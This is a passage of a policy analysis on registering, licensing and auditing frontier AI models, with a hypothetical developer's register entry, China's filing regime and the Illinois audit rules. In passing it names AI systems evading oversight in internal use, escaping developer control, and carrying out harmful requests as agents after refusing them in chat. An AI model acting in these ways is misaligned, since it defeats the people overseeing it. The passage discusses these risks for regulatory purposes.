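All three proposals would keep most of the register confidential. Hadfield compares it to tax, where the government sees commercial details it does not publish. She wants the government to understand what companies are building, and she treats public transparency as a separate goal that other laws can pursue. McKernon and colleagues add that criminals could use published test results to choose which models to misuse, and that details of size and training methods could help competitors or speed up a race between them. They also expect developers to resist a confidential register less than a public one.

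A single break-in to a confidential register could expose every developer's weak points. McKernon and colleagues cite the 2015 breach of the US government's personnel office, which affected 22.1 million records. An authority can limit the damage by collecting only what it needs and storing security descriptions separately from the rest.

They also count the lack of public scrutiny as an advantage of a private register, because it makes the register easier to set up, but it is a drawback for accuracy. A former employee or a rival might notice at once that Larkfield had understated its training data, but only if they could see the figure. An authority could get some of the benefit of public scrutiny by publishing when each entry was last updated and which fields are blank, without publishing the contents.

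Other registers publish some of their information and keep the rest confidential. The EU publishes how companies classify and label a chemical, but not its full composition or manufacturing process. The US drug database shows which medicines are approved but withholds proprietary trial data. McKernon and colleagues propose letting anyone look up whether an AI model is registered, because they want business customers to check before using it.

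The state laws are less precise about confidentiality than the proposals. They require the agencies to publish a list of filers without their contact details, but they don't prohibit publishing office addresses or owners' names. The Illinois General Assembly exempted several records from public information requests, including incident reports, internal-use assessments and unredacted audit reports, but it didn't exempt disclosure statements. Someone who asked Illinois for Larkfield's list of owners might therefore get it, unless a general exemption in the state's information law applied.

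The argument for making registrations public is stronger for AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision. Suppose an agent built on Larkfield's model orders 500 beds for a hotel and nobody pays. The furniture maker needs to know whom to sue. This is why companies have to register a name and an address for legal papers, and Hadfield proposes the same for agents, in a public register. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes Werbach's tiered version. Basic registration would give an agent a unique identifier, and standard registration would add its function, the deployer responsible for it, the data it may access and its degree of autonomy. Legal protections would give deployers a reason to register.

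### A sample entry

The table shows what Larkfield's entry might look like if an authority combined the state statement with the fuller proposals. The first three rows follow the Illinois act. In the other rows, the public column and most of the update rules follow McKernon and colleagues. They would require a complete new submission when a version exceeds the most capable earlier one by about 20%.

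| Field | Larkfield's entry | Public? | How an authority could check it | What triggers an update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company | Larkfield Inc.; headquarters in Denver; one office in Chicago | Name only, at minimum | Compare with company records | New name or office |
| Owners | Two founders, 22% and 15%; three investors, 12%, 8% and 6% | Not required | Ask for the share register | Someone reaches or falls below 5% |
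| Contacts | Head of safety; general counsel; night duty manager | No | Call all three | Any change |
| Model | Larkfield 3, on the market since 2 November 2026 | Yes | Buy access | New version or withdrawal |
| Training compute | 1.06 × 10^26 operations | No | Recalculate; compare with cloud records | 1.27 × 10^26 |
| Size | 400 billion active parameters, 2 trillion in total | No | Inspect the model's files | 20% increase |
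| Training data | 40 trillion tokens of text, code and images; no genetic sequences | No | Sample the training records | 20% increase or a new category |
| Openness | Weights not published | No | Search download sites | Publication |
| Hardware | Trained on rented chips; runs on its own servers | No | Ask the cloud provider | Large change in capacity |
| Tests | Exploited 37 of 100 software flaws | No | Repeat the test | 45 or more |
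| Security | 40 employees can copy the weights; two must approve each copy | No | Inspect access logs | Change in protection |
| Internal use | Writes code and runs experiments for the next model | No | Inspect usage logs | New kind of use; summary every three months |

An official could confirm the company's name, the contacts and the model's release without Larkfield's help. To check the share register and the technical rows, the official would need records from Larkfield or a third party. If the official repeated the software test through paid access, the filters would still be on, so a lower score would not prove the entry wrong.

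An official can find some errors by comparing fields. The declared parameters and tokens imply 9.6 × 10^25 operations for the original training run, and reinforcement learning accounts for the other 10^25 in the declared total. If the company had declared a total of 5 × 10^25, at least one of the parameter count, token count and total would be wrong.

The check must allow for the permitted margins. If Larkfield's active parameter count could be off by 10% and its token count by 5%, their product could be about 15% too high or too low. A 12% discrepancy would therefore justify asking Larkfield to explain it, but not accusing it of misreporting. An authority shouldn't apply the same margins when it decides who has to register. Otherwise, Larkfield could report its 1.06 × 10^26 operations as 9.54 × 10^25, which is within the 10% margin but below the state threshold.

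### How registers go wrong

To find companies that have not registered, an authority needs a list other than the register. McKernon and colleagues point out that developers have reasons not to register, since filing takes time and may lead to further regulation. Hadfield and colleagues expected most registrants to mean no harm, and thought that anyone who evaded such a light duty might deserve closer scrutiny.

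New York and Illinois could start by comparing their lists. Both states use the same definition of a large frontier developer, so a company on only one list should have an explanation, such as having no activity in the other state. Officials could also compare both lists with the EU's list of models and with companies' announcements of new models. Hadfield suggests that customers' software might also check a model's registration automatically each time it calls the model.

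Companies may also fail to report because they read a duty narrowly. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* says that OpenAI did not report the RubyGems incident of May 2026, and suggests that legal uncertainty about what the EU's incident-reporting duty covers may be partly responsible. A registration field that asked for "significant" changes would have the same problem. Numerical triggers, such as a 20% increase in compute, leave less room for interpretation.

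Late filings are easier to spot when a register shows what is due and when. At ClinicalTrials.gov, the US government's register of medical trials, sponsors of many drug and device trials must submit their results within a year of completing the main measurements. The register shows when each trial ended, so outsiders can work out which results are overdue. If New York and Illinois published each developer's filing and renewal dates, anyone could spot an overdue statement.

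An entry can also go out of date even when the supplier meets every deadline. *Law at the Speed of AI* criticises the EU's register of high-risk systems because nothing ties how a system behaves in use to what its entry states. For example, a supplier might register a program that ranks job applicants for a recruiter to review, then later let it reject applicants by itself. The old description would stay in the register until the supplier changed it. McKernon and colleagues' twice-yearly confirmation would give the supplier a regular chance to notice the discrepancy, and would make it harder for the supplier to claim it had forgotten the entry.

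Some entries have every field filled in but contain little useful information. Companies that register chemicals under the EU's REACH regulation submit a dossier of safety data, and a company may fill in a field by arguing that data on a similar chemical make a test unnecessary. A computer can confirm only that the field contains text, so a toxicologist has to judge the argument. The European Chemicals Agency examines a selection of dossiers in depth.

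AI entries can be vague too. McKernon and colleagues warn that developers may keep descriptions of architecture vague because regulators can't easily verify them. Larkfield could answer a question about security with "industry-standard measures" without saying what they are. It would be better to ask how many people can copy the weights and who approves each copy. An official could then check the number against access logs and see whether it has changed since the last filing.

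Finally, officials may collect filings without reading them. Neither state law expressly requires its agency to check the accuracy of disclosure statements, although both allow penalties for false information. If an agency has never sent a filer a question or corrected an entry, its staff are probably not examining the filings. Officials can easily test the contacts by calling them, and unanswered calls would reveal a problem before an emergency. With ten registered developers, calling each developer's three contacts twice a year, once at night, would take 60 calls a year.

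Reading technical entries takes more skill. Hadfield argues that governments should staff a register with people who can build expertise from the disclosures and compare developers. McKernon and colleagues likewise want governments to run the register themselves, with little outsourcing, so that the knowledge stays in the agency. The need for skilled readers is also a reason to start with fewer fields, since a team of five that can follow up on ten short entries may only be able to file ten long ones.

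### Checking entries against cloud records

The most useful outside records may be those of cloud companies, which rent out computers and bill customers for the time. To use this source, President Biden's order required companies that owned very large computing clusters to report each cluster's existence, location and capacity. It also directed the Commerce Department to propose rules under which US cloud providers would report foreign customers who trained large models that could assist cyberattacks. Neither duty remained part of the federal scheme.

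*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) develops the idea for agreements between countries. Organisations that own or use large amounts of AI computing power, including AI companies and cloud providers, would confidentially declare what they own and what they use it for. Inspectors would then check the declarations. A register of individual AI chips would make this easier, but the proposal does not depend on one. A government could start with declarations of ownership, which are less sensitive than declarations of use.

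Suppose Larkfield rented the 20,000 chips for its original training run, which lasted 139 days. The cloud provider would bill it for about 66.7 million chip-hours:

20,000 × 24 × 139 ≈ 6.67 × 10^7 chip-hours

Each chip can perform at most 10^15 operations a second, or 3.6 × 10^18 an hour, so the whole rental could supply at most 2.4 × 10^26 operations. Larkfield declared 9.6 × 10^25 for the run, which is 40% of that maximum. If it had declared 3 × 10^25, the share would be only 12.5%, and an official would have good reason to ask what else the chips had been used for. Larkfield might answer that it had used most of them for experiments or to serve customers, and the official could check that against its job records.

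This check works best when one provider supplies all the chips. If Larkfield divided the rental equally among three providers, each would supply at most 8 × 10^25 operations and might see no reason to report a model above 10^26. Authorities would have to add the reports together and link accounts that a customer rents through subsidiaries. Providers should therefore report customers whose computing use is well below the registration threshold, and identify the parent company behind each account.

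Cloud reports also miss developers that train on their own chips. An authority could check these developers against records of chip sales or electricity consumption, though both give only a rough upper limit on the computing power used for training. Some cloud companies train large models themselves, so their reports on their own clusters would not be independent. Foreign cloud providers may have no duty to report.

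The bill and the number of chips can show that Larkfield's compute figure is too low, or that an unregistered company has rented enough capacity to justify contacting it. They don't show what a customer trained, whether the training data included genetic sequences, or how many people can copy the weights. Someone has to examine Larkfield's own records to check those fields.

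## When registration becomes permission to launch

Officials who find an error in Larkfield's entry can ask the company to correct it, but they need a further power to stop a launch. Registration becomes permission to launch when developers cannot lawfully launch without an entry and officials can refuse one. Illinois meets only the first condition, because developers must file before they operate a frontier model there, but the filing gives officials no grounds for judging the model unsafe.

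A law that requires developers to get permission before launching a model has to settle who can refuse permission, on what evidence and how quickly, and what happens to models already in use. China's regulators put little of this in writing when they introduced their generative AI rules in 2023, and have since worked out much of it in practice.

### How China's filing duty became a gate

China's first algorithm register covered recommendation systems, such as those that choose videos for a social media feed. A 2022 rule required providers to file within ten days of starting the service. This suggests a simple registration after launch, according to *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, a study by Bit Wise based on official documents and interviews with Chinese lawyers in 2024.

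*生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析* (解 and 赵, 2023) explains that Article 17 of the 2023 Interim Measures applies the same filing procedure to generative AI and adds a security assessment. In practice, Article 17 covers most public chatbots and image generators. The article's text does not require services to get official approval.

The lawyers nevertheless described two procedures: the original algorithm filing, which is largely a formality, and a second filing for public generative AI, in which officials test the model before launch and can keep asking for changes. Scholars disagreed about what to call this. Angela Huyue Zhang wrote that many companies only had to register their assessments with local offices, while Matt Sheehan wrote that regulators were in effect licensing models by withholding acceptance until they were satisfied.

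Later official documents support Sheehan. The Beijing government's *Beijing's First Foreign-Invested Enterprise's Large Model Passes State Filing* (2025) describes Mercedes-Benz's voice assistant as "approved for operation" after review by several national authorities.

Distributors also help enforce these launch requirements. On 31 July 2023, two weeks before the Interim Measures took effect, a leading app store announced that it was removing nearly 100 apps that offered ChatGPT services. According to 解 and 赵, the store cited earlier rules on synthetic media and told developers that they lacked the permits needed to operate in China.

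### From self-assessment to filing number

The Guangzhou government's guide for companies, *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, sets out the steps. If Larkfield wanted to offer its chat page from Guangzhou, it would first ask the provincial cyberspace office for a filing form. It would then assess its own service and submit the results with its privacy policy, service agreement, rules for the people who label its data, blocked keywords and test questions. It would also provide some test accounts with its moderation filters on and others with them off. Chinese reviewers can therefore see more of how the model itself behaves than testers who buy access.

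A national standard that took effect on 1 November 2025 describes how to do the assessment. It is formally only recommended, but its introduction says it supports filing. CSET's English translation, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), lists 31 risks. Eight concern what the standard calls socialist core values, such as inciting subversion of the state and promoting terrorism. Nine are forms of discrimination, and 12 are commercial violations or infringements of other people's rights. The last two, inaccurate and unhelpful answers, matter for sensitive services such as medical information.

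Developers must sample each source of training data before collecting from it, and leave it out if more than 5% of the content is illegal or harmful. The standard then suggests these checks:

| Check | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| People read the training data | 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images | 96% acceptable |
| Software scans the training data | 10% of each type | 98% acceptable |
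| Model answers questions about the 31 risks | 1,000 questions marked by people and 1,000 by software, from a bank of at least 2,000 | 90% acceptable in each |
| Model receives questions it should refuse | 300, from a bank of at least 500 | Refuses at least 95% |
| Model receives questions it should answer | 300, from a bank of at least 500 | Refuses no more than 5% |

The last check stops a developer from passing with a model that refuses everything sensitive. The questions in this check must cover China's political system, history and ethnic groups, among other subjects. But Euronews (2024) reported that the rules had led China's most popular chatbots to decline questions about the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. The developer prepares both banks of questions, so the result depends heavily on which subjects it puts in each.

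The provincial office reads Larkfield's documents and tests the model. If the office isn't satisfied, Larkfield changes the documents or the model in line with its comments and resubmits. Once satisfied, the office forwards the application to the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator, which reviews the documents again and does its own technical assessment. If the application succeeds, Larkfield receives a filing number; otherwise it has to start again. The Guangzhou guide sets no deadline for either review and describes no appeal.

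The regulator publishes the successful filings. Its latest notice, the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), requires apps to prominently display the name and number of the model they use. A company that builds an app on a listed model goes through a lighter local registration, for which the Guangzhou guide doesn't require a security assessment report. Since 9 November 2026, companies have filed through a single website that also covers older kinds of algorithm, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于互联网新技术新应用信息服务备案系统上线的通告* (2026).

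Updates get less attention than first launches. The standard calls for developers to repeat their self-assessment after an important update but doesn't define "important". In September and October 2026, the regulator recorded a change to only one existing filing, although its list held more than 1,100 services. So officials who tested Larkfield's March version might never test the November one.

The pass marks suit a regulator of published content, which can tolerate some bad answers and deal with complaints. They are much too loose for the dangers that the US state laws address. A model can pass with 100 unacceptable answers to 1,000 questions, but one correct set of instructions for making a pathogen could lead to a disaster. None of the 31 risks specifically covers help with weapons or cyberattacks, or a model escaping its developer's control.

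Sampling the training data has a similar weakness. Suppose Larkfield trained its model on 40 billion documents and one in 100,000 explained how to grow a dangerous virus. The model would have learned from 400,000 such documents, but a random sample of 4,000 would have only a 4% chance of including one.

### Delays and refusals

By 31 October 2026, 1,245 generative AI services had completed the national filing, and local offices had registered another 955 apps that use filed models. The national total was 64 in December 2023 and 302 a year later, according to Cui (2025). MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) reported that it had reached 748 by the end of 2025. The regulator added 133 services in September and October 2026.

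The review takes two to five months, and developers must finish a model before they submit it, according to ChinaTalk's *China’s AI Landscape*. They therefore pay for training before they know whether they can launch. Beijing officials said in February 2026 that individual guidance for applicants had cut the city's average from four months to two, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026).

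Nobody outside the government knows how many services officials have turned away, because the regulator publishes only successful filings. One lawyer told Bit Wise that a company can't really fail, since it can adjust its model and try again. A Hangzhou AI company's model failed the first round for unclear reasons and passed after months of "guessing and adjusting", an employee told the Financial Times, according to NBC Chicago.

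In May 2024 a Chinese news outlet counted 305 models in the country, about 45% of which had completed the filing. The others were not necessarily refused, because research institutes had built 60 of the models and may never have planned to release them.

Unlimited attempts also give a weak model more chances to pass by luck. If 89% of a model's answers were acceptable, it would pass a 90% test on 1,000 random questions about one time in six. Over five attempts, each with new questions, it would have about a 60% chance of passing at least once, even if the developer changed nothing.

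Apple's experience in China shows that a filing can delay a well-known product. Apple launched Apple Intelligence, a set of AI features for its devices, in the United States in October 2024. The Chinese regulator approved it only in July 2026, and Apple would reportedly work with the Chinese companies Baidu and Alibaba to offer it, according to Tate (2026), in *Apple Intelligence finally gets regulatory approval in China*. Finding partners may account for some of the delay.

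The July filing covered iPhones, and Shanghai's regulator added tablets and laptops in November, according to EconoTimes' *Apple Intelligence Gains China Registration for Tablets and Laptops* (2026). Filing numbers have begun to appear in other permits. China Daily's *Apple Intelligence approved for China, Cook says in Shanghai* (2026) reports that when Apple renewed the telecoms licence for its folding phone, the record included the filing number of the language model on the device.

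Chinese authorities also act against products that are already online. The first phase of a 2026 campaign dealt with more than 14,000 AI products that broke the rules, according to Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026). That total doesn't separate products launched without filing from those with other violations, so it doesn't show how many companies skipped filing.

### What other licensing authorities examine

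US authorities have licensed drugs, aircraft and nuclear plants for decades. The table compares what they examine with China's filing.

| Licence | Evidence | Time for a decision | What it covers | Powers afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New drug, from the Food and Drug Administration | Clinical trials, label and manufacturing | Goal of ten months for a standard review and six for a priority one, after initial screening | One product, for stated conditions and doses | Can withdraw approval |
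| Aircraft type, from the Federal Aviation Administration | Analysis, ground tests and flight tests against published standards | Often several years | One design, which every aircraft of the type must match | Can order repairs or ground the fleet |
| Nuclear plant, from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Reactor design, site, security, staff and emergency plans | At most 18 months for a new reactor, under a 2025 presidential order | One plant and its operator, at first for up to 40 years | Keeps inspectors at the plant and can shut it down |
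| Public AI service, from the Cyberspace Administration of China | Self-assessment, documents and tests of the model | About two months on average in Beijing | One public service | Can act against services that break the rules |

Convergence Analysis (2024) expected many drug requirements to transfer directly to AI models, including independent safety testing before release and monitoring afterwards. An AI regulator could use both, but a drug trial works because it tests one compound against one condition. An aircraft certificate likewise depends on a fixed design and known limits, such as maximum weight and speed. Manufacturers need approval for major design changes, which is practical when a design stays in production for decades.

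Larkfield's model has neither a fixed design nor a defined use. Larkfield produces a new version every six weeks, so if each needed a two-month review, the second would be ready before officials had decided on the first. A certificate for the first version would also provide little evidence about the safety of the emergency department summariser, which depends partly on its deployers.

Nuclear licensing applies better to AI because the regulator examines the operator as well as the reactor before the plant starts up. An AI regulator could ask who can copy Larkfield's weights, how the company tests updates and how quickly it can withdraw a bad version. The answers would remain useful when the model changed, and would also cover the model's use inside the company. But nuclear engineers can calculate how a reactor will behave if a pump fails, while AI researchers have no comparable way to predict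 what a new model will do.

US rules on dangerous pathogens and toxins offer another precedent for checking the holder. According to McKernon and colleagues, laboratories must register and disclose who has access, inspectors confirm what they report, and key staff undergo background checks. Officials can run such a scheme without predicting the result of every experiment. The EU's chemicals law goes further for substances of high concern, which need special authorisation, while most substances only need registration. An AI law could likewise require registration for every frontier model but permission only for some, or only for steps a developer can't reverse, such as publishing the weights.

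### The argument over licensing frontier models

Anderljung, Barnhart, Korinek and colleagues made the best-known case for requiring permission before launch in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023). They argued that dangerous abilities can emerge unexpectedly, that developers struggle to prevent misuse of a released model, and that abilities spread quickly once others can copy or reproduce a model. They proposed safety standards, registration and reporting duties, and ways to make developers comply. One option was to require a licence to release a frontier model, and possibly to train one. A regulator that can refuse a licence can act before release, whereas a fine comes after the harm, and no company could pay for the damage caused by a pandemic.

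In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (2024), Guha, Lawrence, Gailmard and colleagues examined whether disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing were feasible for AI, and doubted that a government could license AI well. A licensing authority needs a measurable safety standard, and AI tests are too immature to supply one. It also needs experts, who are scarce, to apply the standard. Without them, reviews will be slow or superficial, and a costly procedure may protect large companies from new competitors.

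The weakness of the tests is the most serious of these objections. Supporters of licensing can reply that Larkfield relies on the same tests when it decides for itself whether to release a model. Under licensing, though, the company bears the burden of proof, so if the results are inconclusive, the authority can hold the model back without proving that it is dangerous. The public benefits if the model is dangerous, but loses a useful product if it isn't. A poor test can also do more damage once it has legal force, because developers will train their models to pass it and customers may take the licence as proof of safety.

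Whether a licence protects incumbents depends on its cost and on who needs one. If an application cost $2 million, it would add 1% to the cost of a $200 million training run, but two-thirds to the cost of a $3 million one. A high compute threshold would exempt smaller developers, but also small models with dangerous abilities. Critics had reason to be suspicious of licensing, because Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, proposed a licensing agency to the US Senate in May 2023. Two years later he told senators that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous.

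China's list has grown almost twentyfold in less than three years, so a check before launch need not halt an industry. But the Chinese tests are far less demanding than a serious search for dangerous abilities, and the list doesn't show which companies gave up.

### Proposals since 2025

In September 2025 the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would prohibit the release of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations unless its developer took part in a Department of Energy testing programme. Violators would be fined at least $1 million a day. The bill sets no pass mark for the tests, so it doesn't have to define a safe model, but it also leaves unclear what officials could do about a developer that cooperated fully and got alarming results.

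Amodei's proposed power to block or reverse releases would go further. McKernon and colleagues, by contrast, oppose adding licensing requirements or mandatory standards to their register. They would enforce registration by fining developers a percentage of their turnover and banning other companies from using unregistered models. That ban would turn the register into a licensing system if officials could refuse to register a model. A legislature that wants only a register should therefore require officials to accept every complete entry.

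One compromise would be to follow US merger law, which requires companies planning a large merger to notify the government and usually wait 30 days. Officials who object must ask a court to stop the deal; otherwise it can go ahead. Under a similar rule, Larkfield would submit its test results 30 days before releasing a new frontier model, while routine updates would need only a record of its own tests. The deadline would prevent an indefinite delay like the one the Guangzhou guide allows. But it would also allow a dangerous model to be released whenever an understaffed agency failed to review the results in time, so the agency would need the power to pause the deadline while it waited for missing evidence.

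Any such law would also have to deal with models already in use. If the authority ordered Larkfield to switch off its model on the day the law took effect, 6,000 products would fail, including the one that summarises notes in emergency departments. The authority could instead give existing models a date by which to apply and let them run until it ruled on the application. If it found a danger, it could order Larkfield to block the dangerous function, stop accepting new customers or return to an earlier version. None of these orders would affect downloaded copies, so advance permission matters most for publishing weights.

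## Setting what an audit checks and how certain it must be

From 2028, Illinois will require Larkfield to hire an auditor every year, though state officials will have no power to hold back the company's next model. A company can pass one kind of audit and fail another in the same month, so the requirement means little until someone decides what the auditor examines, which criteria apply and how much evidence the conclusion needs.

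### What an auditor can examine

Suppose six auditors visit Larkfield in March 2028, each with a different task.

| What the auditor examines | Criterion | What the auditor finds | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance with a statute | Large developers must keep a current disclosure statement on file | Larkfield filed on time and its details are correct | Pass |
| Compliance with its own safety framework | Larkfield adds safeguards before releasing any model that exploits more than 20 of 100 software flaws | The model exploited 37, and Larkfield added safeguards a week before release | Pass |
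| Truth of its safety claims | Larkfield's website states that outside experts tested the released model | The experts tested an earlier version | Fail |
| The model's behaviour | With safeguards on, the model should exploit no more than five of the 100 flaws | It exploits four | Pass |
| Security | An intruder posing as a contractor should not be able to copy the weights | Hired testers copy them in four days | Fail |
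| Decision-making | The people who approve a release must see the test results first | They approved the release on Monday and got the results on Wednesday | Fail |

Larkfield could truthfully advertise that it had followed its framework and that its model had behaved well in tests. But a thief who copied the weights could run the model without the safeguards, and the model would again exploit 37 flaws instead of four.

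*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls this kind of mistake an abstraction error, in which an auditor is right about one part of a company and people draw the wrong conclusion about the whole. It describes three causes besides strong product security that hides weak protection of the weights. An auditor may examine the best-known model while a version built for one customer has weaker filters. Larkfield may give the model a new tool or loosen a filter after the audit without changing the weights. Parts that are safe separately may be unsafe together, as when a model refuses a harmful request in a chat but carries it out over many steps as an agent.

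The paper concludes that auditors should look at the whole company, including its computing hardware and how it makes decisions. Hardware matters because unexplained use of chips may point to a model the auditor wasn't told about. Several of its authors work for organisations that test or audit AI and would benefit from broad audits, but the errors they describe are real. A narrow audit can still be useful if its report makes clear what the auditor left out.

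### What Illinois requires from 2028

The Illinois General Assembly put the audit clause in Section 10 of its act and limited the audit to "compliance with the requirements of this Section". Levi and colleagues and the law firm Cooley describe the audit as covering the whole act, but the text is narrower. Under Section 10, a large developer must:

- write, publish and follow a safety framework, and review it every year
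- publish a transparency report with each new or substantially modified frontier model
- send the state summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use
- avoid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and about its compliance with the framework.

Other sections cover the disclosure statement, the duty to report incidents and the protection of whistleblowers. An Illinois auditor would therefore check whether Larkfield kept its promise about safeguards and whether its statement about outside experts was misleading, but not whether its disclosure statement was correct. The framework must cover the security of unreleased weights and the decision to release a model, so the auditor would check both against what Larkfield had written about them. The clause does not expressly require the auditor to test the model.

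Legislators may have intended a wider audit. The Illinois act's audit clause leaves out incident reporting, but another section lets developers follow a designated federal rule instead of the act only if that rule requires outside audits of both risk assessments and incident reporting.

The auditor must report whether the developer has "substantially complied". The report must also describe and explain any material deviations and include any recommendations the auditor has for improvement. The act does not define "substantially" or "material". Suppose Larkfield commits in its framework to having an employee review every request within a day of its filters flagging it as weapons-related. If the filters flagged 10,000 requests in a year and staff reviewed 300 of them late, an auditor might well find substantial compliance. It might reach the opposite conclusion if all 300 came in the week after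 a launch, when nobody was on duty.

The report must also assess in detail the company's internal controls, which are the arrangements it uses to make sure it follows its own rules. This includes whether the company has put senior staff in charge of compliance and given them enough authority. If Larkfield added the safeguards only because one engineer remembered the promise, it complied, but its controls were weak. A stronger control would block any release until the head of safety had signed a form. This part of the report may be the most useful, because good controls also cover model versions the auditor never sees.

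The rest of the report lists the people who took part in the audit, their conflicts of interest and how the auditor manages them, the methods they used, and the kinds of information they reviewed. The lead auditor must sign the report.

The Illinois clause requires a developer to retain an auditor every year but doesn't specify which months the audit must cover. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024), which governs audits of large online platforms, requires the period covered by each audit to start where the previous one ended. Without such a rule, Larkfield and its auditor could agree to examine only a quiet month. The Illinois clause also doesn't set a level of assurance, and only refers auditors to "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices".

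### When the developer writes the framework

The main objection to this kind of audit is that Larkfield writes the framework its auditor checks it against. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) raised the underlying problem with California's law, arguing that a developer could write that it does almost nothing about catastrophic risks because it considers them unimportant, and could drop an inconvenient promise by publishing an updated framework. Illinois's law has much the same design but adds an audit, so even a strict auditor could correctly report that a company had followed its framework when that framework did almost nothing about catastrophic risks.

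The audit may encourage developers to make weak promises. Illinois can fine developers that break their own frameworks, so Larkfield's lawyers would have reason to replace "more than 20 of 100 flaws" with "where appropriate". NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) notes that several companies already make commitments too vague to audit, such as saying they "may also solicit external expert input".

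The same article calls the Illinois audit "relatively modest" but defends it, partly because experts still disagree about safety benchmarks. The law firm Akerman compares the approach to US securities law, which requires companies to disclose information and leaves the public to judge it. On this view, the auditor only has to make sure that what Larkfield discloses matches what it really does.

Supporters can also point to three limits on what a developer may write. The act lists ten subjects that every framework must address, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities, the security of unreleased weights, and internal use of models that might get around oversight. Larkfield therefore cannot leave out internal use, but it only has to describe how it "approaches" each subject, and the act sets no minimum standard for the approach.

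One of the ten subjects is how the developer incorporates national and international standards and industry-consensus best practices. If other companies had agreed to test whether every model could help with pathogens, Larkfield would find it hard to explain why it didn't. This limit adds little while the agreed practices are vague, but it will strengthen if the industry agrees on detailed ones.

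The ban on misleading statements applies even if the framework promises little. If Larkfield claimed that its safeguards reliably prevented cyberattacks after its own tests had shown them failing a third of the time, an auditor could report a violation. The act excuses statements that the company made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. It also does nothing about a company that openly admits its safeguards are weak.

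Changes to the framework are harder to audit. Suppose Larkfield raised its limit from 20 flaws to 40 the day before it released a model that exploited 37. It would have to publish the new limit and a justification within 30 days, but it would not need outside approval. An auditor who applied the framework in force on the release date would find that Larkfield had kept its promise. A careful auditor would also report when the limit changed and who approved the change, so that readers could judge the reason for it.

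Together, these rules make it harder for a developer to stay silent or mislead the public, but they still allow it to set weak limits for itself. To prevent that, someone outside the company would have to set at least some of the limits.

### Criteria from outside the company

NetChoice's *Testimony in Opposition to Illinois SB 315* (2026) argued that companies could not comply with the audit clause because no recognised standards or methods existed for auditing the safety of frontier models. Part of the testimony attacked a ban on "unreasonable" catastrophic risk that is not in the enacted law. The objection about standards is partly right. Accountants have general standards for planning an audit and weighing evidence about almost any subject, but these do not specify what a safe AI company must achieve. Three documents partly fill that gap.

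The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is the closest thing to a set of criteria for frontier models. Companies sign it voluntarily and can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety and security chapter covers models with systemic risk and names four risks that signatories must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Signatories also define measurable risk tiers. An auditor could check whether Larkfield had set a tier for cyberattacks and compared its model's score of 37 with that tier. But Larkfield would choose the tier itself, so the code only partly answers the objection that companies write their own criteria.

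ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, sets requirements for managing AI within an organisation, including responsibilities, risk assessment, internal audits and the correction of problems. Companies can already get certificates for it. An auditor using the standard would ask who at Larkfield was responsible for the software test and what they did with the result. The standard applies to a hospital that uses AI as well as a company that trains it, so it contains no limits for dangerous capabilities. A company can also seek a certificate for only part of its business, so the stated scope is the first thing to read.

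The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its AI Risk Management Framework in 2023 and a supplement on generative AI in 2024. The framework organises its advice under four headings: govern, map, measure and manage. The supplement covers 12 risks, including help with weapons, and suggests more than 200 actions. NIST wrote both as voluntary guidance, so an auditor would first have to turn the advice into requirements. For example, advice to test a system regularly could become a rule that Larkfield must test every version before release.

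An auditor could combine the three, taking management requirements from ISO/IEC 42001, the list of risks from the EU code and practical measures from NIST. The auditor still couldn't use them to determine whether 20 exploited flaws is the right limit. But if the auditor showed that Larkfield had chosen this number itself, a regulator who found it too high would know what to change.

### Limited and reasonable assurance

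Accountants usually offer one of two levels of assurance. For limited assurance, they do less work and report that they found nothing to suggest a material error. For reasonable assurance, they collect enough evidence to state that the company complied in all material respects. The European Commission requires reasonable assurance in its platform audits and defines it as "high but not absolute".

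Sampling illustrates the difference. Suppose Larkfield reviewed 5% of its 10,000 flagged requests late, and the auditor considers that a material failure. A random sample of 20 reviews would include no late ones about 36% of the time (0.95^20 ≈ 0.36), compared with about 5% of the time for a sample of 60. An auditor who found no late reviews among 20 could say only that nothing suspicious had turned up, but finding none among 60 would give the auditor a much better basis for saying that Larkfield had kept its promise.

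A larger sample helps only if the records are genuine. If Larkfield had changed the times in its log, the auditor could read all 10,000 entries and find nothing wrong. An audit that has to detect deception needs evidence that the company doesn't control.

The level of assurance also has to suit the claim. Larkfield's auditor can easily get reasonable assurance that the company published its framework by checking the website. Getting the same assurance that no employee has trained a secret model is much harder. A single level for the whole audit would hide this difference, so the audit report should state the level for each conclusion.

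### Four levels for AI audits

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which differ mainly in how far the auditor has to trust the company.

| Level | Typical length | Main evidence | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Tests of one system, and company statements that the auditor mostly accepts | Dangerous capabilities that standard tests reveal; obvious gaps between policies and documents | Capabilities that take skill to bring out; undisclosed models; deliberate concealment |
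| AAL-2, moderate | At least several months | Repeated company tests, samples of logs, decision records and interviews | Carelessness; selective reporting of good results; gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined | Problems outside the sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Continuous monitoring and authority to examine anything | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion between several parties |
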